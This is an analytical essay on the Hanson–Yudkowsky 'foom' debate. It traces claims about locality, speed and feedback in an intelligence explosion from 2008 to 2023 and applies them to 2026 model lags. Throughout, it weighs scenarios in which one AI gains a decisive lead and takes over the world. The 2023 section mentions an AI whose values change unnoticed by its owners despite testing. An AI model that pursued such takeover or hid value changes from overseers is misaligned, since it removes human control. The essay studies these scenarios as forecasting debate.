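The faster the leader is improving, the larger the gap in ability that a given lag produces. Mozilla combined its figure of 4.4 months for the lag with an estimate that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the lag is four-fifths of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated for leading models in November, they can handle tasks about 2.3 times as long.

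If capability grows exponentially and the rival follows the leader's path at a fixed lag, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. The table applies this formula to Raschka's 93 days and to the middle of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity.

| Leader's doubling time | Advantage with a 93-day lag | Advantage with a lag of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
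| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| One month | 8 times | 90 times |
| One week | 10,000 times | 320 million times |

The same three months could thus be a minor commercial advantage or an overwhelming one. Yudkowsky had described an extreme case in "Total Nano Domination". Emulated researchers run ten thousand times as fast as people, and one state discovers how to make them 50 percent faster still, fifty minutes before anyone else. Those fifty minutes give the state's researchers almost a year of thinking time, in which they might find several more improvements of the same size. He thought an advance that would be just another technology story today could then become "the key to world domination".

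The lag might shrink as growth speeds up, however. A rival has to learn of an advance, reproduce it, train a new model and test it. If AIs do most of that work, they could speed up the copying as well as the discoveries. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the gap in ability doesn't change. For example, if both fall from four months to two, the leader is still twice as capable. But some delays, such as building data centres or getting round export controls, may not shrink as fast as research time does, and rivals can't distil the leader's best model if the leader stops selling access to it.

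Recent lags show no clear trend. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026, but Ergo was 175 days behind a month later. Because progress at the frontier sped up over these years, a lag of the same length now leaves rivals further behind in ability than it did in 2024.

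## What each side said it rejected, December 2008 and June 2011

On 7 December 2008 Hanson wrote that the discussion had taken more time than he had planned, and began to close it with the post "Wrapping Up". Yudkowsky answered the next day with "True Sources of Disagreement". Hanson replied on 10 December with "What Core Argument?", and on 11 December Yudkowsky posted "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions without the reasons for them. He wrote the list because Hanson had portrayed him as telling a saga in which a few geniuses build a god. Yudkowsky said this summary did not represent his views "even poorly".

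The posts and the comments below them show where each man stood on each claim.

| Claim | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | Doubts this most | Expects one AI to pull away once it passes a critical point |
| Speed of one system | Thinks the rate in Yudkowsky's scenario is far too high | Expects a rise that people would call fast, but doesn't need it to take a week |
| Speed of the whole economy | Expects a doubling time of a week to a month | Thinks this forecast leaves out minds that are faster and smarter than people |
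| Feedback | Accepts that it exists, but doubts that it is strong enough | Expects it to be strong and sustained above a threshold |

Neither man gave a probability for any single claim. The only figures were still those from 18 November, which apply to the whole package.

### "The real sticking point"

Yudkowsky had written on 1 December that Hanson objected to the "local" part of his scenario. This correctly identified Hanson's emphasis but left out his other objections. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson also wrote that the growth rate Yudkowsky expected seemed much faster than historical trends suggested, and that the mathematics behind it was unpersuasive. He then added that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

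Hanson asked readers to imagine a large community of AI developers who have real customers, follow common standards, share content and compete for market share. Their systems improve mostly by accumulating content, and the more content a system has, the faster it adds more. Hanson thought the whole AI sector might grow very quickly through this feedback, but he found it hard to imagine the growth being local, with one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

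Hanson thought one project could pull ahead only if architecture mattered much more than content and someone found many powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, and so helped it find the next, would make it about a million times as effective, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world. In AI research he had seen only endless variations on a few old architectural ideas.

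Yudkowsky said little about rivals in his closing statements. He complained that economists treat minds as black boxes, but admitted that he didn't "spend much time thinking about more than one box at a time". This is a serious gap, because locality concerns how one mind compares with all the others. In his list of positions, he never said outright that one project would outrun the rest. He came closest when he said that a well-designed mind would learn so efficiently that "local pipelines" would be enough to teach it. He meant a small group of programmers at first, and later a huge pool of electronic data. If he was right, any AI, including a rival, could manage without an economy of specialised suppliers.

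By 9 December both men were also writing about "nonlocal" fooms. Hanson thought Yudkowsky feared even these, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he did. He feared them because he expected the AIs to cooperate in cutting people out of their legal system. This use of "foom" again left out the locality that was part of Yudkowsky's own definition.

### How fast one system would have to grow

In *What Core Argument?*, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky expected a single AI to grow from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world within roughly a week. He guessed that this meant more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or sixty doublings. (Twenty orders of magnitude is really about sixty-six doublings.)

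He explained in a comment that the figure measured total capacity to do things, something like economic output. The world's population is on the order of ten billion, he reasoned, so an AI that can take over the world must have roughly ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person. The rest of the figure reflects that the AI presumably starts out far less capable than a person.

Sixty doublings in a week means one every 2.8 hours. Hanson himself forecast that the world economy would double every week to every month, which is 60 to 260 times slower. He called the faster rate, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, "far beyond" what most AI researchers and growth economists would estimate. He therefore rejected the speed claimed for a single system as well as its lead, but accepted that the whole economy might grow extremely fast.

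However, his two objections overlap, because about half of the growth he calculated is needed only for the AI to outweigh everyone else. Without that half, the AI would double about every five hours, which is still much faster than anything Hanson expected.

Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that it would take some number of years to push the AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it reached nanotechnology, and by more after that. The next day, in his list of positions, he allowed for a foom that took two years.

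He didn't combine these figures himself, but the table shows the doubling times they would imply if the stage before nanotechnology took up the whole period.

| Version | Growth | Time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky | 60 doublings | one week | 2.8 hours |
| Yudkowsky's correction, in a week | 2 to 6 orders of magnitude | one week | 8 to 25 hours |
| Yudkowsky's correction, in two years | 2 to 6 orders of magnitude | two years | 5 to 16 weeks |
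| Hanson's forecast for the world economy | not fixed | not fixed | 1 to 4 weeks |

In the slowest version of Yudkowsky's scenario, a single AI grows no faster than Hanson expected the entire economy to grow one day. Hanson could hardly reject that version because of its doubling time, so he would have to object that one AI could not grow that fast alone while everyone else stayed behind.

He did so in a comment on Yudkowsky's list, writing that if the foom took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". The lead in a slow foom therefore depends on secrecy, and Yudkowsky's arguments about brains and algorithms provide no evidence about how well a project can keep its secrets.

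Yudkowsky also thought that "a week" sounded shocking only because people think slowly. A two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week. In "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", posted on 9 December, he argued that an AI that fooms at all will probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the range between them isn't very wide. At that speed, these limits are about a week and more than a century. He called this an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold but only denies an unlikely outcome, like telling someone that they won't win the lottery.

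The range is a small part of his scale, which ran from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe. As with the soft-takeoff keyhole, it is a much larger part of a scale closer to what anyone expects. If the scale runs from one second to ten thousand years and each factor of ten is equally likely, the chance of a time between a week and a century is about a third.

### Feedback and what slows it down

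Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's growth mathematics left too much out. He had already argued that real economies are full of feedback loops but seldom accelerate. Anyone, he argued, can pick two factors that help each other, ignore diminishing returns and everything else, and get growth that accelerates to infinity. He held that a real foom would need a loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects".

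A small model shows what he meant. Suppose chips and software both start at level 1, and each improves at a rate equal to the product of their levels. Both reach infinity after one unit of time. If each also gets harder to improve in proportion to its own level, the feedback loop remains, but both grow exponentially and reach only about 2.7 in that time.

Feedback could still be strong under this objection, but nobody can infer an explosion from the existence of a loop without also measuring what holds the loop back. Hanson made the same point on 9 December, when he wrote that how easily minds can be improved, and how much the improvements add to their productivity, was "exactly the debate we've been having". That is a question about feedback, although two days earlier he had named locality as the point of disagreement.

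Yudkowsky answered that diminishing returns probably wouldn't set in until some time after human intelligence, because the human mind has so many visible flaws. He said scientists spend little of their thinking on the key insights and much of it on red herrings and silly ideas. He estimated that correcting this would speed up the thinking part of science by at least three orders of magnitude. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

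Hanson's reply is good. Yudkowsky's list of flaws is evidence that much better minds are possible, but not of how hard they are to design. Even a thousandfold gain is only ten doublings, a sixth of what Hanson thought a takeover required. It is, however, within the two to six orders of magnitude Yudkowsky had in mind.

### An argument about models

Part of the closing exchange was about method. Hanson still preferred the tested concepts of growth economics and called Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization "unvetted". Yudkowsky replied in "True Sources of Disagreement" that Hanson's models were full of black boxes that behaved like people but cost less. He thought the most important events would happen inside the boxes, as minds became larger, faster and better designed.

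In the same post he compared his model of emulated researchers running on their own chips with Hanson's published growth model, and asked which was based more on experience. He thought his own was at least as good. In the comments, Hanson pointed out that he had written about communities of faster emulations, and that any model used for forecasting must leave out detail. He added that growth specialists could best judge the two models, and offered to consult his colleague Garrett Jones.

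This changed which claim they were debating. Both models describe a whole civilisation, and neither includes a leader or any rivals. Jones might have helped them decide how fast such a civilisation would grow, but he could not have settled whether one project would leave the others behind. Yudkowsky's demand to look inside the box similarly shifted attention from how many powerful minds there would be to how powerful one mind could become.

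### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011, on a motion that was mostly about locality. As Hanson gave it in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post published four days later, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

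Someone who expected the economy to double every week could vote against this motion if they thought the gains would be widely shared. The motion was also weaker than Yudkowsky's own theory, so a voter who expected a few companies to own most of the new economy could support him without believing that one AI would take over the world.

Yudkowsky used most of his opening to explain the different meanings of "singularity" and Good's idea of smarter minds building still smarter ones. He then described "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds some deep insights of its own to what others have published and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He reached the question of locality as his five minutes ran out, naming Hanson as by far the strongest critic of a localised explosion.

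Hanson began with locality, comparing the basement team to a James Bond villain and to Captain Nemo, who in the film invents submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons with only a few helpers. He said that real inventors depend on a large economy and can't stop others from copying them. He thought that about half of farming's spread came from the first farmers taking over territory and half from their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them.

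The rest of the discussion was mostly about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple, because people have only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Hanson again compared minds to cities and predicted that few New Yorkers would move to a new city in the desert just because it had a better street plan.

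This was the old argument about lumpiness, so it did bear on locality. Hanson said the machine in the basement would need many powerful insights to beat the world, and Yudkowsky answered that it might need only one or two. This was consistent with his earlier guess of ten, which was for the insights people still needed to build an AI, not the ones that would put that AI ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky eventually noticed that Hanson was making two different objections. Hanson first granted that the economy might grow much faster once machines held more of its knowledge, but asked why one basement project should beat all the others. Soon afterwards he questioned the speed itself, arguing that computers had existed for decades without greatly changing the rate of growth. Yudkowsky wanted to separate the question "Does that potential exist?" from "Is that potential centralized?" He accused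 Hanson of wavering between denying that anyone could build far more capable machines and saying that many people would build them together.

The complaint was fair, and Hanson's answers to the audience made his position clearer. One person asked whether the owner of a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could use it to take over the present world. Hanson had no doubt of it, and thought a phone-sized object would probably be enough. Another asked whether self-improving software might change his mind. Hanson said that the debate was about "how local that rate of change might start". He argued that steady progress in self-improvement would not give any team a large advantage unless that team had an insight the others lacked.

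He also described a case in which he would worry about locality. An emulation that is almost right is useless, while one that is right works as well as a person, so there is a sharp threshold. The danger depends on which of the necessary technologies arrives last:

- If scanning comes last, a large consortium will probably pay for the final scan, so no small team gets ahead.
- If models of brain cells come last, nobody can predict when someone will succeed, and the first team may find that it can run a great many copies cheaply.
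- If cheap computing comes last, the first emulations will be expensive and their owners will gain little power from them at first.

Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. But he now accepted that a large local lead could arise without an AI improving itself.

An audience member then asked whether a faster rise, from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability, was more likely to be local. Yudkowsky thought so. Hanson agreed if all other speeds stayed the same, but said that a year would be a long time in an economy that doubled every month. In his example, the AI would fall behind because it would become a hundred times as capable during the year while the economy grew about four thousandfold.

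Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said he knew of no group of companies that traded discoveries with one another but not with outsiders. He said research was either public or private, and his institute planned to keep its most important insights private. Hanson replied that companies in Silicon Valley accept that their secrets will leak because they benefit from their neighbours' leaks. He said a team with thirty insights that its rivals lack might still have only a small lead if the rivals have thirty of their own.

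Yudkowsky conceded that a 10 percent lead would not be decisive in real life, though "only because the market is inefficient". He mentioned an analysis by Shulman in which a company whose emulations ran 10 percent faster would soon control the entire market. But he also recalled a study that found some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took ten years to go out of business.

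In his closing remarks, Hanson repeated that growth could be very quick on a world scale and that the issue was how local it would be. Yudkowsky argued that intelligence consists of a few major systems, much as a body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones, so the first working prototype would have a large advantage.

Before the debate, 45 people supported Yudkowsky and 40 supported Hanson. Afterwards, 32 supported Yudkowsky and 33 supported Hanson. Hanson won because he lost fewer supporters. He gave the result little weight because he thought people with contrarian views usually win such debates.

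### Hanson's summary of the debate

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. He also stated Yudkowsky's argument better than he had in 2008. In the new version, one team builds an AI around a powerful insight that human brains can't use, and the AI then finds further insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, even though those teams share their results. An argument for locality has to compare the AI with its rivals, as this version does, but his 2008 paraphrase had compared a machine with a human brain.

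Hanson added that the advantages of silicon and of code that can modify itself did not count as insights of this kind, because every competing team would have them. Self-modification could thus speed up the whole field without giving any one team a lead. The distinction is useful, but it assumes the teams get these advantages at about the same time. The first team whose AI is clever enough to improve its own code has that advantage to itself until another team catches up.

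He then listed six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for expecting very powerful insights, and answered each one.

| Yudkowsky's reason, as Hanson reported it | Hanson's response |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Clever people may tend to have children together, or brains may differ in some general resource |
| Human reasoning has many known flaws | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the flaws may do little harm in real decisions |
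| Humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees | Humans were first to accumulate enough culture, and chimpanzees could not copy them |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Nor can people with low IQs, who have the same brain architecture |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, not a new kind of brain |
| Researchers on general AI concentrate on architecture | Most AI researchers collect small insights |

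Hanson's answer about chimpanzees is a weaker reason than the others to expect no large lead. If culture has a threshold, and the first species to cross it took all the gains, then a small initial difference did produce extreme locality. Hanson defended his answer with his earlier point that improvements spread among people far more easily than they had spread to chimpanzees.

His own case relied, as in 2008, on studies that trace most of the value of innovation to small improvements. He also argued that humans, farming and industry had each raised growth mainly by helping innovations to spread. He credited recent successes in AI mostly to cheaper hardware and to better ways of combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

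Hanson concluded that superintelligent machines would exist, and that their abilities would come mainly from vast amounts of content and computing power. He thought it "quite unlikely" that one team's architectural innovation would take an AI from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. The claim he rejected combined locality (one team) with speed (a few weeks), even though the debate had separated the two.

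## The 2013 follow-ups and later attempts to state the claims separately

After the Jane Street debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky seldom argued at length, but each kept restating the disagreement. In the ebook, *Debating Yudkowsky* is followed by two shorter texts from early 2013, Hanson's post "Foom Debate, Again" and Kaj Sotala's summary of the whole exchange. The ebook ends with Yudkowsky's much longer technical report. All three texts separate some of the claims that make up "foom" and treat others together.

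### A restatement and a summary

Hanson wrote his post in answer to Yudkowsky's complaint, in June 2012, that arguments about AI tend to become "reference class tennis", in which each person insists on a favourite comparison. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's favourite was the comparison with farming and industry, and that nothing would persuade him to give it up.

In "Foom Debate, Again", Hanson first restated what he took Yudkowsky to believe. On this view, the ability to change its own mental architecture gives an AI such a strong advantage that a cheap, unnoticed AI of low ability could become powerful enough to take over the world, perhaps in a weekend. This summary combines all three claims, because it says that self-improvement drives the growth, that the growth could take only a weekend, and that a single AI could gain enough power to take over.

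In his reply, Hanson separated the claims to some extent. He again compared the scenario with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, but drew only weak expectations from these precedents about how often such events happen, what causes them and how unequally the gains are distributed.

Hanson granted that AIs able to redesign minds would be something new. But he argued that many dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, with only three sudden, lasting speed-ups. If there were sixty such factors, the chance of any particular one causing a speed-up would be about one in twenty. This is a reason to doubt that self-modification will be the next great cause of growth. It is consistent with Hanson's view that something will eventually speed up the economy again, and it has no bearing on whether one project would take the gains. On that question he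 relied on his older claim that each transition had spread its gains more equally than the last, a trend with only three data points.

Sotala separated speed from locality more plainly than either debater usually did. He defined an intelligence explosion as a machine becoming better than people at designing machine intelligences, which might lead to a series of ever more intelligent machines that leave humanity far behind. This definition does not specify how many machines are involved or how quickly the process happens. Sotala could therefore write that Hanson also expected an intelligence explosion, but a more decentralised and less threatening one that "could still be pretty fast" compared with today's economy.

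Sotala, however, described a "hard takeoff" as an AI rapidly gaining enough power to become the dominant force on Earth, which combines speed with locality. He also summed up Hanson's examples of ordinary feedback, such as larger populations producing more inventors, by noting that none had led a single entity to take over the world. Hanson had used those examples in 2008 mainly to ask whether feedback makes growth accelerate, which could happen for everyone without anyone taking over.

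Sotala also listed three things that Yudkowsky thought determine how fast a search for better designs progresses: the resources put into it, how efficiently it uses them, and how easy it is to find a better design near the current one. A feedback loop increases the resources and the efficiency. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly nearby improvements become harder to find.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

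Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the feedback claim into a question that economists could study. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more or better. The "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are the extra ability it gains this way. The improvements die away if these returns are small, but if they are large, each improvement helps to produce a bigger one.

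He distinguished this from a general speed-up of the economy, such as the one in Hanson's model of brain emulations. He wrote that the model was not meant to represent anything smarter than a human, though its doubling times of months might sound startling.

He also returned to nuclear chain reactions and added what his 2008 comparison had left out, which was how long each round takes. The first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were delayed, meaning they came from the later breakdown of fission products and not, like prompt neutrons, from the splitting atoms. Without the delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the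 reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

For an AI, an improvement that requires a new chip factory is like a delayed neutron, while rewriting code is like a prompt one. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would choose the quick improvements even if each was small. He compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 percent in an hour. If the AI could keep reinvesting at the second rate for a year, it would multiply its starting amount about 6,300 times. The comparison treats the strength of feedback and its speed as separate quantities, which is a clear improvement on the 2008 posts.

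He then described three scenarios.

| Scenario | Returns | Who does the improving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence fizzle | *k* below 1 | Nobody gets far | Life continues mostly as before |
| Intelligence combustion | *k* slightly above 1 | The whole world economy | Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps to a doubling time of a month to a year |
| Intelligence explosion | prompt *k* far above 1 | One AI | The AI quickly gains a huge advantage over people |

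Yudkowsky attributed roughly the second view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this was fair. He also warned that the three scenarios combine several things that might vary independently. The combustion scenario pairs modest returns with many contributors, and the explosion scenario pairs enormous returns with a single AI. The table has no row for enormous returns shared by thousands of firms, or for modest returns that one project keeps to itself as it slowly pulls ahead.

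Yudkowsky loosened two parts of his earlier account when he described a typical explosion. Getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence could now take anywhere from seconds to years. The project no longer had to be a small team in a basement, and might belong to a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. One possible trigger was that somebody with money would run existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of hardware.

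He added in a footnote that a particular AI might need centuries to become superintelligent, but that this would hardly matter because people would keep trying other designs, and a faster one that started later would overtake it. The world would therefore see a fast rise unless every possible design was slow. This is a good argument about speed, but it weakens the case for a lasting lead, because the first AI to start improving itself might not win.

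Yet the same report combines the claims again in its summary of the "intelligence explosion thesis". According to that summary, recursive self-improvement lets an AI grow quickly by human standards, so people can't count on reacting in time, and the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI may largely determine the future. The last step assumes that no second AI catches up.

### What human evolution can show

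Most of Yudkowsky's evidence for large returns came from human evolution. In 2008 he had argued that the later steps towards human intelligence did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. In 2013 he objected to his own argument on the grounds that anyone can pick three named fossils, but the intervals between them mean little unless the improvements were of similar size.

Yudkowsky replied that brain size rose roughly linearly over time, or slightly faster. He argued that if better minds had become much harder to evolve, chimpanzees should have reached at least simple speech during the very long time our ancestors would have needed to develop full grammar. He added that only one species dominates through intelligence, while none of the millions of poisonous species has poison good enough to dominate the rest.

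Yudkowsky next argued from genetics that the benefit of each successful mutation can't have dwindled to almost nothing as brains improved. A mutation that gives its bearers a fitness of 1 + *s*, compared with an average of 1, has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to 8,750 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, so mutations with much smaller benefits would hardly have spread at all.

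The mathematics sets a lower bound on the gains in fitness, which aren't the same as gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if everyone prefers clever mates, being very slightly cleverer can bring many more descendants. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus. He also thought that selection for intelligence had probably become stronger over time, so progress could have stayed steady even if a given amount of selection came to achieve somewhat less.

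Yudkowsky also considered that the record might make the evolution of intelligence look easier than it was, because we can only look back from a planet where it happened. If many people each have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred, the few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hardest lock as on the others, so their times won't show which lock was hardest. Yudkowsky argued from this that very hard steps in evolution should be spread out over the Earth's history, and that the development from *Australopithecus* to modern humans was too short to be one of them.

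The evidence from evolution supports feedback, though less firmly than Yudkowsky suggested. It makes it unlikely that better minds become drastically harder to find just below the human level, and he saw no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above it. But the evidence applies equally to one laboratory and to a hundred that improve together. Human ancestors left all other species behind, which Yudkowsky explained by saying that their genetic improvements couldn't spread to chimpanzees, but this doesn't show whether an AI's improvements can spread to other AIs.

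### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky began his section on this matter by asking why the most advanced country isn't pulling further and further ahead, as it should be if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out.

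He then described two extreme kinds of takeoff, which differ in many ways.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different for AIs to trade what they have learned | Similar enough to trade knowledge and code |
| Projects | Few, and mostly secretive | Very many |
| Source of an AI's improvement | Mostly its own work | Mostly the rest of the economy |
| Very large minds | Stay unified | Split into parts with their own goals |
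| Discoveries | The finder keeps them | The finder sells them, as a novelist sells a book |
| Late stages | A sudden jump turns a seven-day lead into control | Rivals stay close at every stage |

Yudkowsky pointed out that these features need not go together. Here he separated the claims more carefully than either man did elsewhere. His distinction allows for mixed cases such as 2026, when a few companies kept their best models private but built them to similar designs, and rivals followed within months.

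He then partly undid the separation by arguing that large enough returns would produce a local foom whatever the other features were. He gave a deliberately extreme example, which even he found implausible, of a trick that gives its discoverer superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology within five seconds. Nobody else is likely to find the same trick in those five seconds, but the conclusion depends on the rise being shorter than the delay before a rival makes the same discovery. If the rise takes two years, as Yudkowsky had allowed in 2008, rivals have two years to find the trick, and secrecy and the number of projects matter again.

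Yudkowsky still expected a local foom, mostly because he expected very large returns and, to a lesser degree, because AI designs seemed to him so different and incompatible. He had moved towards Hanson on incompatibility, since open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and Hanson had given reasons to expect AI designs to converge. Yudkowsky wrote that a shared rise was now "not completely unthinkable". He also thought the outcome might depend on policy, because a careful project with enough money and talent might gain a decisive lead even in a world that would otherwise have shared the gains.

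A different argument for one AI beating the world appears earlier in the report. Yudkowsky thought human civilisation was less formidable than its seven billion brains suggest, because most people aren't scientists, scientists spend little of their time on real insights, and much of their effort goes into learning what others already know. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the thinking humanity actually puts into the relevant problems. He mentioned Garry Kasparov's win in a chess match against "The World" as evidence that crowds think inefficiently.

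This argument compares an AI with people, so it doesn't show how an AI would fare against other AIs. Yudkowsky noted that whenever someone assumed a single leading AI, Hanson would ask what happens if there are many AIs of about the same ability. Yudkowsky doubted that this was useful, since he expected a local foom. But people debating whether a foom would be local can't assume the answer, so Hanson's question is the right test.

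### How little it might take

I. J. Good had imagined an intelligence explosion beginning with a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at everything. Yudkowsky thought a much less capable machine would be enough. Natural selection can't write a computer science paper, yet it produced human minds after trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI might be much cleverer than natural selection and much less clever than a human programmer, but make far more attempts than the programmer and immediately use each success to improve its search.

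He knew of two combinations of cleverness and effort that had not set off a foom: the AI programs of the time, and about sixty years of work by human researchers. Each attempt that goes beyond all earlier ones brings a new chance of a foom. Since none had occurred, he thought the next attempt would probably fail too, but that an eventual foom was much more likely than one on the next attempt.

He based this on Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After 98 failures, the rule gives a 1 percent chance of success on the next attempt and a 50 percent chance of at least one success in the next 99. The rule ignores everything except the count of failures, so it is only a starting point for someone who knows almost nothing else.

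Yudkowsky's upper limit for the threshold was an AI like a very fast version of the mathematician John von Neumann, able to pursue many lines of computer science at once. He thought that if even that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His best guess was well below this limit but well above an improved compiler. By 2026 AI was helping to speed up research at Anthropic, so developers had moved some way into that range without causing a foom of the kind he described.

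The threshold is only the point at which feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself, so a single AI or a whole population of AIs together might cross it. However, Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI would need more skill in computer science before it could start improving itself, because it would have to prove its changes safe, so a less careful rival might start first.

Yudkowsky ended by proposing a way to make the dispute more exact. Each side would write down curves relating investment to results, say which ones the historical evidence rules out, and state how irregular it thinks the remaining ones might be. This would have helped, because anyone who draws such a curve has to specify whose investment and whose results it describes. Hanson was sympathetic to formal models but wary of reading too much into them. After seeing a draft, he told Yudkowsky that leaving a factor out of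 his own model did not mean he considered it negligible.

### Hanson's key question

In 2014 Hanson read Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and had the same objection to it as to Yudkowsky's views. He still could not accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources becomes strong enough within weeks to take over the world.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. Fast takeoffs last minutes to days, moderate ones months to years, and slow ones decades to centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He also defined a "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. His graph showed one system's ability rising past two flat lines, one for the ability of a single person and one for the combined ability of humanity.

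Hanson objected to the graph's flat lines. If they stay flat while the system climbs, the project can't be sharing much of what it learns, and the rest of the world can't be improving much by itself. Drawing them flat therefore assumes locality without giving a reason to expect it.

Hanson then asked how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined, when they were already trying as hard as they could. Feedback would not explain this if it worked almost as well outside the project as inside it, because better software would then help make better software everywhere and the project would gain no advantage. He distinguished feedback from locality more clearly here than in anything he had written in 2008.

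Hanson compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal, and who might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson thought a capable mind would need thousands of good software modules.

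Hanson's question was good, but later developments have undercut his reason for doubting any answer to it. He treated intelligence as a collection of separately built modules. Developers have since trained single networks that handle a very wide range of tasks, so one project can improve many abilities at once. Its rivals can do the same, however, and his question still needs an answer.

### Fifteen reasons in *The Age of Em*

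Hanson restated the scenario again in *The Age of Em* (2016), in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. In this version, the AI has to become better than the rest of the world at innovating or at stealing, and the takeover happens within days to months. The team also has to find a powerful set of design ideas first and keep them secret long enough.

He then gave fifteen reasons to think the scenario unlikely. Many repeat or extend his 2011 points about architecture, hardware, primates and human biases. In the last few, he wrote that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence isn't vastly more valuable in research than in other work.

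If they are right, almost all of these reasons count against a huge, sudden gain in ability, whether one project makes it or the whole world does. None directly concerns how long a team could keep its discovery secret, although secrecy is essential to the scenario as Hanson describes it. One commenter thought the studies Hanson cited were much less conclusive than his wording suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

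Another commenter, J. Storrs Hall, thought Hanson was probably right that there would be no foom but described a different kind of feedback. Once AI visibly worked, it would attract money and talent, which would produce better results and attract still more money. He compared this with aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. Such a loop can make a whole field progress quickly even if no machine improves itself, and it fairly describes what happened to AI over the next ten years.

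### Multiplying the conditions

In 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson began to argue that foom would require a list of unlikely conditions to all be met. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by the podcaster Liron Shapira, quotes several of them. One AI project would have to stumble on an extremely potent innovation and stop others from using it. The resulting system would have to be far smarter in nearly every important area, able to coordinate its enormous operations, and an agent with its own plans rather than a tool.

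In another essay that year, Hanson put the overall probability at much less than 1 percent. He wrote that very lumpy advances, advances that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project are all rare, and that an advance with all three features would be rarer still. The AI would also have to become an agent, its values would have to change radically as it grew, and its owners would have to miss the change despite heavy testing.

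The invented percentages below show how such a list lowers a probability. In the first column, someone judges each condition separately, by how often it holds for technologies in general. In the second, the same person judges each condition assuming that all the earlier ones have come true.

| Condition | Judged separately | Judged given the earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The advance is very lumpy | 10% | 10% |
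| It improves a broad range of abilities | 20% | 60% |
| One project keeps it secret for long enough | 20% | 50% |
| The AI acts as an agent | 50% | 80% |
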